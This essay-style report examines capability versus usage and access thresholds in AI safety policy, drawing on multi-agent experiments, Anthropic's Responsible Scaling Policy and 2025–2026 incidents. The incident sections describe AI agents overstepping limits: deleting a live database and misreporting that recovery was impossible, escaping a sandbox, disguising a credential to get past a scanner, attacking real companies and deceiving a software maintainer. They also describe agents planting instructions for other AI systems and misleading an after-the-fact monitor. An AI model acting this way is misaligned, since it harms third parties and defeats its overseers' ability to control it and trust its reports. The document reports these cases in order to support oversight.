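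Identical agents worked on the same game and wrote their findings in a shared log. Each had to start with a different approach and could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing that it worked better.

A lone agent failed to solve one game, LP85, in all 64 trials, while teams of five solved it in 65 per cent of theirs. Given those 64 failures, a lone agent's chance of solving the game is unlikely to be above about 4.6 per cent. Even at that rate, at least one of five agents working separately would have solved it only about 21 per cent of the time, so extra attempts alone do not explain the result. Agents in a team could use what one of them learned on an early level instead of each discovering it themselves.

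Across all 25 games, teams of five solved 8.0 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five separate agents. It would have taken about 33 separate agents to match the team. Most of the improvement came from a few games, though, and 21 of the 25 remained unsolved. Communicating agents also did worse than separate ones when each had fewer than about 400,000 tokens of output to use. On a set of command-line tasks with no reliable way to rank partial solutions, two agents that communicated did no better than two that did not.

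The newest controlled comparison is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers gave 100 copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, up to 12 hours on each of 12 automatically scored tasks. The copies worked either as 100 lone agents or as ten separate teams of ten, and on four of the tasks also as a single team of 100. The best of the ten teams beat the best lone agent on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its score was 27 per cent higher on average. It also beat the team of 100 on all four of that team's tasks.

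Their explanation starts from the expected best score in N independent attempts, which is

μ + σa_N

if scores follow a bell curve. Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary, and a_N depends only on the number of attempts. It is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Teamwork raises μ instead. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, the best of ten lone agents scored 69 on average and a team of ten scored 79. A single team of 100 also has the benefit of teamwork but gets only one attempt, and its members tend to copy one another until they are all pursuing the same solution.

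Several small teams of a weaker model can also beat a stronger model at the same cost. When the task was to translate a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent beat a team of ten Qwen agents. But eight Qwen teams could be run for the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, and the best of those teams scored 52, against 48 for GPT-5.6-sol. Qwen teams won equal-cost comparisons like this on four of eight tasks.

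One of the 12 tasks tested hacking, a capability that safety frameworks track. Agents had to exploit a known flaw in a web browser, since repaired, and were scored from 0 to 16 by how far they got. Lone agents averaged 3.75 and teams of ten averaged 5.40. Based on fitted bell curves, the best of 100 lone agents would score roughly 6 and the best of ten teams roughly 7. Even the teams remained far from a complete attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluations of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do.

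### The trouble with counting copies

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call the number of copies "an inadequate measure of effective capability" in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October paper on possible routes to catastrophe. To do useful work, copies need computing power, energy and often local information, tools and permissions. Their outputs may not be independent, and they may not coordinate reliably. Sienicki and Sienicki ran no experiments to test this argument, but the experiments above mostly support it. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies are best understood as an amount of labour rather than a level of skill.

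*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes replacing the count of agents in a team with an estimate of how many contribute independent evidence, using a formula fitted to a small trial. For some teams this estimate has a ceiling, and once it is reached, more agents add nothing. The ceiling is another consequence of the shared errors that make correlated failure possible.

Extra agents can also make the result worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), going from one agent to eight cut a Llama model's accuracy on logical reasoning by 27 per cent, apparently because the agents' reasoning conflicted. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent when building applications, and larger teams used more tokens to coordinate.

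Adding a managing agent does not reliably solve the problem. Teams with a manager did best on Kim and colleagues' finance tasks, but Wang and colleagues found that such teams did worse than lone agents on the three tasks they report. The workers had to wait for instructions and could learn from one another only through the manager. Outside the laboratory, agents cooperated without a manager in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

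Compute is another limit. In earlier cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling added 10 points, going from 10 to 60 per cent would take five doublings, or 32 times the original budget. A company or government could afford that for a valuable target, but a hobbyist probably could not.

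### Which thresholds copies could cross

Running many copies is most likely to help a model reach a capability threshold when the threshold concerns finding and exploiting software flaws. The work is easy to divide because each agent can search a different program, and an agent can usually check whether an exploit works. Part of OpenAI's definition of Critical capability also requires success against many well-defended systems, and more copies can search more systems. Extra copies would help much less if breaking into the best-defended systems took an idea that none of them had, or if an attack had to work the first time on a live target.

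Thresholds for speeding up AI research are a mixed case. Several of Wang and colleagues' tasks involved such research, including making programs run faster on AI chips, and teams of ten did better than lone agents on most of them. A company could probably use thousands of mediocre agents for work like this. But there is no automatic way to score decisions about which research is worth doing, and an experiment that takes a month will still take a month however many agents the company runs.

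I would expect copies to matter least for a threshold about guiding a novice through building a biological weapon.

All copies have the same weights, so they lack the same knowledge. A wrong step may show up only after weeks in a laboratory, and a thousand conflicting sets of instructions could leave the novice worse off than a single set would.

None of this strictly requires a usage threshold, because a developer could run a capability test with teams of agents and many attempts. The result would hold only for the number of agents and amount of compute tested, so the developer would have to repeat the test if customers began running much larger teams.

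## Incidents in which access mattered more than the number of copies

In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, a single agent or a handful of agents caused trouble on real systems. Because so few agents were involved, these incidents provide some evidence about the effect of access. A capability test, even with a thousand agents, would not measure how much damage one agent can do with the access it already has. The incidents are easier to compare when we separate what the model was able to do, what its instructions and settings allowed, and what it tried to do.

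CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, likewise treats a model's dangerous abilities and its misalignment as separate questions. It counts access, authority and tools among the resources an attacker may already have, and considers which missing ones AI could supply. In most of the incidents below, by contrast, the models had the skills they needed and people supplied the access.

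### An agent with access to a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live company database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

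Deleting a database takes very little skill. The agent's instructions forbade it, but the agent still had access to the live data, and nothing in the software prevented the deletion.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent said it had panicked after its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without reliable knowledge of why it acted. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. He recovered it himself, but a user who believed the agent might have given up.

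Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for undoing changes, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit the code. These measures can limit damage even if the model behaves no better. With the databases separated, the same agent could ignore the same instruction and destroy only test data.

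More copies would have made little difference to Lemkin, since one agent was enough to delete the database. They would matter to Replit if thousands of customers gave its agent the same access. A capability threshold would not have helped in either case, because deleting a database is far less severe than the harms that OpenAI's thresholds, for example, are meant for.

### A model that got round its limits

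Replit's remedy works only if the agent cannot get past the separation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that got past some of its limits. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring.

One of the model's tasks was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the workplace chat service Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed environment for running the model safely, blocked outside access. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

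The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company quickly closed the entry, six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On another task, OpenAI's model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential to get it past the scanner, and openly wrote that this was its purpose.

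Here the model's ability extended its access. A restriction that contains one model may not contain the next, so a developer has to test it again with each new model, even if nobody has changed any permissions. This supports capability testing, and it means that the factors in the formula for expected harm are not independent.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because each step may look harmless alone. The monitor can pause the work until the user decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.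 In one missed case, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. "Access" here mostly means which people could use the model. OpenAI does not list narrower permissions for the model itself among the changes, although a monitor that can stop a session has a similar effect. The company paused access because of what the model had done in use, which its tests before deployment had failed to predict. It does not cite a High or Critical capability level as the reason.

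### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had breached three real organisations in six runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

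In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a piece of secret information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. The prompts did not limit where the models could look, and the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products were off.

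| Model | Actions on real systems | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Nearly always treated them as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and took user data; in one run it also deleted a user account | Recognised the company as real but continued |
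| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security firm's database | Kept concluding that they were simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems after its own target shut down | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

In each run, one instance worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. According to Anthropic's July account, the models used basic techniques and did not exploit complex vulnerabilities. The early Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, months before Mythos 5 was released, so an older model could also do this kind of damage once it had the connection.

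As with other rare failures, the number of runs still affected whether anyone would see an incident. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate among runs that had an open connection is unknown and could be much higher. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model mistook the same real company for its target in the same flawed environment, which is a small example of correlated failure.

Anthropic does not mention a capability threshold in its accounts of these incidents. Developers use tests like these to find out whether a model has reached such a threshold, so a model may have some of its most dangerous access before anyone has decided what safeguards it needs.

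### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In these UK government tests, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block harmful hacking. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs (8 per cent).

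| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to follow. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

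The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and their settings technically permitted everything they did online. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with safety training would need to be told. But some of their actions broke GitHub's terms of service, and AISI had never intended the challenge to include deceiving strangers.

Internet access also let separate agents work together. One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The agents had made themselves something similar to the shared log that the researchers gave the puzzle-solving teams in Park and colleagues' experiment.

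AISI compared a new test environment with an existing one, and both had internet access. It reports no comparison without internet access and no runs with the classifiers on. Without internet access, an agent could not have reached real people unless it escaped, but it might have tried the same things on simulated people or given up. The figures don't show which it would have done.

We also can't use these incidents to separate the effect of access from the effect of a faulty task. In several runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The error is only part of the explanation, because some agents with all the necessary instructions behaved the same way.

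There were fewer than 19 independent failures, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The 10 runs were not fully independent either, as later agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence of how they behave, because they averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 8 per cent of runs would have nearly an even chance of not misbehaving in any of nine. AISI does not claim to know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Its tests were meant to measure the models' greatest abilities, and it does not report that any model crossed a threshold.

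### Configuration error or misalignment

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had reason to think everything around them was simulated, because they had been told so in their prompts. It was also somewhat encouraged that its most recent model, an internal research model, had stopped after recognising a real company.

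A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational failure and two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when it could cause harm. In September, Anthropic published a full assessment and withdrew its original interpretation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

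The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

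Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 per cent. Only a blunt statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. If the attack had been an honest mistake about whether the systems were real, the stronger evidence should have changed the model's behaviour more.

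The internal research model's decision to stop also looked less encouraging on closer study. In replays from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. But when Anthropic gave it an explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target had gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a configuration error had disabled the command for quitting. Having a way to stop may have mattered as much for these two models as the open connection.

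The results for Opus 4.7 are the strongest evidence that the set-up was to blame. Further evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it engaged with the real site from about 69 to 23 per cent. Most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An explicit note from the operator cut the share to zero.

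Anthropic also replayed the same situations with other models. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of replays and the newer Opus 5 in all of them. Access and evidence were the same, so the difference came from the models. But Opus 5 was not reliably safer, since it almost never held back at a decision point from the internal research model's run. These replays covered a single step in a run that another model had begun, so they are only a rough guide.

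In simulated hacking tests that each model carried out from the beginning, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the models it compared, so ranking them by capability would not have identified Mythos 5 as the most concerning. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

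Training seems to be part of the cause. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that included accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released the version without these exercises because employees found it more usable and the two had seemed about equally well aligned. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake.

The configuration error let the models reach real systems, but it does not explain why they attacked them. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, which is probably right. But isolation would have prevented the harm whatever the models' motives, so this does not show that the models behaved well. Anthropic found no sign that its models had aims beyond the task or tried to hide their actions. Mythos 5 was still misaligned if misalignment means acting in ways that a developer and users would reject.

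Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked the model to attack anything. The incidents at Replit and OpenAI show that agents also overstep limits during ordinary work, though with milder consequences. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. For now, the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic itself, although its second account is less flattering than its first.

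Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to cut off internet access by default, check that each task can be solved, and state the limits as instructions instead of describing the environment. Clearer instructions should help, but their effect can fade within a few turns, and a 30-hour run contains a great many turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40 per cent if the reminder had come three turns earlier.

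A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews work afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen did catch these incidents reliably. A closed connection does not depend on a person or monitor interpreting the model's reasoning correctly, but OpenAI's contest entry shows that a persistent enough model may still find a way through.

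## A threshold based on use and access in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A developer can usually cut an agent off from the internet during a test without losing much, but agents that help write its training code need access to that code to do the work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, now has a usage threshold meant for systems that need this kind of access.

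### From research ability to reliance

Like OpenAI's framework, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, relied on capability thresholds. One of them, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model reached this threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

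The threshold was based on research skill because Anthropic's main concern at this level was sabotage by AI systems working inside the company. A model that can do a junior researcher's job will presumably get that job and the access that comes with it, so the threshold used ability as a stand-in for use. Ability is a poor stand-in if a company hands over much of the work, and the access, before the model can do the whole job.

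The threshold was also hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic was therefore already doing much of the work the threshold was supposed to trigger, though it had not judged that any model had reached it.

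Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect two weeks later and introduced the new threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists no changes to that threshold since then, so the current wording is probably close to the original.

### The definition, clause by clause

Version 3.4 lists its thresholds in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", although its introduction calls them all capability thresholds. The relevant threshold is "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which the table defines in parts.

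| Part of the definition | What it concerns | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People rely heavily on the AI systems | Use | How much reliance counts, and how to measure it |
| The systems have "extensive access to sensitive assets" | Access | Which assets, and whether reading them counts as much as changing them |
| They have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed work and subterfuge | Capability | What test result counts as moderate |
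| They could plausibly carry out sabotage if something directed them towards it | Use, access and capability together | How likely "plausible" is |
| The sabotage would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe | Severity | How large an increase is substantial |

A system has to meet all these conditions. A highly capable model that works only on isolated puzzles does not qualify, and neither does a widely used chatbot with no access to anything sensitive. But the capability condition requires only moderate ability, well short of what a model would need to replace a research team. A company could therefore make an existing model meet the threshold just by letting it change training code without review.

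The definition is based on what the systems could do if they aimed to commit sabotage, whether someone gave them that aim deliberately or they acquired it by accident. It does not depend on their propensity to sabotage. This makes sense for a trigger, because a developer who had to prove that a model was inclined to sabotage before taking precautions would probably act too late. Evidence about propensity becomes relevant afterwards, when the developer argues that the deployment is safe.

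The definition also does not mention the number of copies. More copies will usually mean more reliance, but one instance could satisfy the definition if it controlled an important system, while a million instances with harmless tasks would not.

Under the severity clause, fifty deleted databases would not count, however much they cost in total. But the clause covers harm that starts small and grows, as when an AI system tampers with the training of its successor or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where systems have opportunities to do this, and perhaps later in governments and other high-stakes settings.

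The definition's main weakness is that it has no numbers. Anthropic could have set a limit on, for example, the share of code changes that no person reviews. Without such a limit, reasonable people could disagree about whether a company has crossed the threshold, much as people at Anthropic struggled with AI R&D-4. But a simple number could also be misleading, because a company whose agents write most of its code under careful review may be safer than one whose agents write a tenth of its code without review.

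Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and the internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. It always includes an internal model in this second group if it deploys the model for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", so inclusion can depend on how a model is used. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a further analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. Both rules compare one model with others, so neither would clearly apply if Anthropic gave more access to a model it had already analysed. The public might not hear of that change until the next report.

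### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. For misalignment, Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. The industry recommendation goes further and says a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage of the kind in the definition. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

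At first, according to the policy, the argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the models cannot do. So even with a trigger based on use and access, the first line of defence is a capability test. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on some combination of:

- restricting access, dividing systems into compartments and reviewing code;
- tests showing that the models cannot commit irreversible sabotage, which would usually have to go unnoticed;
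- monitoring or limiting what the models do inside the company;
- evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage their users.

The policy includes two promises to delay development, both of which depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic clearly has the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. These promises, and the rule requiring outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research.

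A model that crossed only the misalignment threshold would therefore not trigger a delay or a mandatory outside review. Anthropic would have to discuss the model in its Risk Reports, which it publishes anyway.

### Criticism of version 3

Critics of the rewrite have mostly objected to this loosening of the company's promises. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy set out the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep risk acceptable, and Anthropic had committed to pausing. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical blog post, objects that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. It also examines how much Anthropic had benefited from people acting on those promises.

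Anthropic replies that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stopped while the others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to the same critical post, Karnofsky, whose 2024 sketch of tripwires described if-then commitments, advocated the change and now regards the strategy of specific commitments as an error. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

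That warning fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word. It is weaker evidence that the old promises were worth much, since Anthropic could withdraw them just when competition made them hard to keep. Any usage threshold that a company sets for itself has the same weakness. Fewer copies and narrower permissions slow down the company's own work, so it has a reason to interpret "highly relied on" in its own favor.

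The rewritten policy may still address misalignment risk better in one respect, because its regular Risk Reports give outsiders something to examine whether or not Anthropic thinks a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case only if it judged that a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and that judgment was subjective.

Anthropic keeps a separate document to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The blogger thezvi objects to this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, taking it as a sign that companies will write one submission for the law and a different one "for real". The usage threshold is part of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company can change with its board's approval.

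### Thresholds that already count scale

Karnofsky's argument that a well-chosen threshold already accounts for mass use fits some of Anthropic's thresholds. According to the changelog for version 2.2 of the policy, the danger behind the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons involves large numbers of users with access to a model without safeguards.

The threshold for automated research depends more directly on scale. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. In the first, AI models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. Nobody could establish this by testing one copy, because it depends on a whole workforce and the cost of running it. But this case still concerns what models *could* do, so the result would be the same whether Anthropic ran only a few closely monitored copies or gave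 thousands of copies access to all its systems.

The second case depends more on actual use. AI capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. That must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

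Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computation each year and use it three times as efficiently, so their effective computation grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would therefore mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase in one year, rather than an 18-fold one. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because other bottlenecks might remain.

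The result of this test depends partly on how many agents a company runs and how much work it gives them. But the test measures their effect on the speed of progress, and faster progress doesn't always mean that a misaligned model could do great harm. A company might double its pace while restricting its agents' permissions and checking their work, or it might let its agents work unsupervised and progress no faster than before.

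In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Its reasoning is that the current trend may continue without accelerating if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect self-accelerating AI research, but Anthropic could come to depend on AI for most of its research without reaching it. A threshold based on reliance and access would cover that case.

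OpenAI's rule about large-scale internal deployment also concerns use, but it applies only to models whose abilities reach the High cyber level. In Anthropic's policy, use and access help determine whether a system reaches the threshold. But OpenAI's rule requires safeguards before deployment can go ahead, whereas Anthropic mainly promises to report.

### The activation in November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research, not the one for misalignment. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes documents Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator before its stock-market listing. On 2 November, the company stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations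 for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the day before. It did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. The model also did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on acceleration it only expects.

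Allowing this makes sense because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, and Anthropic admits that it has in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. Measures of use and access can avoid this delay. A company can find out today how many agents it runs and what they can reach, even if it cannot yet tell how much they speed up its research.

The threshold was also hard to apply even with a number attached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version of the report, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at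 METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed at that point. METR's estimate of the more recent speed-up was also about a factor of two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. After reading the estimate, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical significance when the uncertainty is that wide.

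Outsiders cannot easily check the decision, because Anthropic kept some of its forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, and he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave Anthropic as the main judge of when its threshold applies.

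Anthropic's plan for the automated research threshold includes ambitious research on security, systematic alignment assessments and an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. These are controls on use and access, so this threshold may provide some of the protections that a usage threshold should. The plan also called for Anthropic to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a goal of this kind in October, for its filters against chemical and biological weapons. This helps against misuse by customers but does little about a misaligned model inside the company.

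It is less clear whether the activation triggers Anthropic's promises about delay. Those promises mostly concern models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 has crossed it. The promise for when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop", so an expected model might count. But for that promise to apply, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

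### The pause on general release

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and set out steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the six-week training delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger.

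Anthropic can still use its models internally during the pause on general release. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company is holding back some frontier models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse, but smaller-scale internal research will continue. The pause limits how widely models are deployed, which should help if the danger comes from customers, but it does not address the near-term danger that the misalignment threshold describes, which comes from AI systems with extensive access inside AI companies.

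Under a separate measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that improves on earlier capabilities before using it for research on future models. Work on security and alignment can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Scripps News also mentions "costly delays" to both internal and commercial launches, so some models may have reached Anthropic's staff later.

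The wait gives people time to study a new model before it can influence its successors, which the policy identifies as the most concerning route to catastrophe. Two weeks is short, though, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. A model that behaved well while people examined it could still cause trouble later. As Business Today describes it, the 14-day rule restricts when capability research with a new model can begin, but doesn't limit how many copies Anthropic may then run or what they may access.

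## Claude inside Anthropic and the risk of using a better-aligned model more

Anthropic expects its misalignment threshold to apply first to AI systems with extensive access inside AI companies, and its own staff use Claude with similar access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company assessed in April 2026, describes the model as the best-aligned it had trained, by essentially all available measures. But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

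Both claims can be true, because better alignment lowers only one factor in the expected harm, the rate of harmful attempts.

### The mountain guide

Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger. This is because clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs, and these guides can take them to more remote and dangerous places.

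The comparison combines the effect of the guide's skill with the effect of the work people hand over because of it. The formula for expected harm can separate the two. In this invented example, a new model replaces an old one whose expected harm was 100 units.

| Change | Effect | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | – | 100 |
| Better alignment: a fifth as many harmful attempts per task | × 0.2 | 20 |
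| Greater skill: attempts succeed 1.5 times as often and do twice the damage | × 3 | 60 |
| Greater use: four times as many consequential tasks | × 4 | 240 |

With these figures, the new model would be safer than the old one if people used both in the same way. It is more dangerous only because people use it more. But if greater skill had multiplied the harm by six instead of three, the new model would have been more dangerous even without the extra use.

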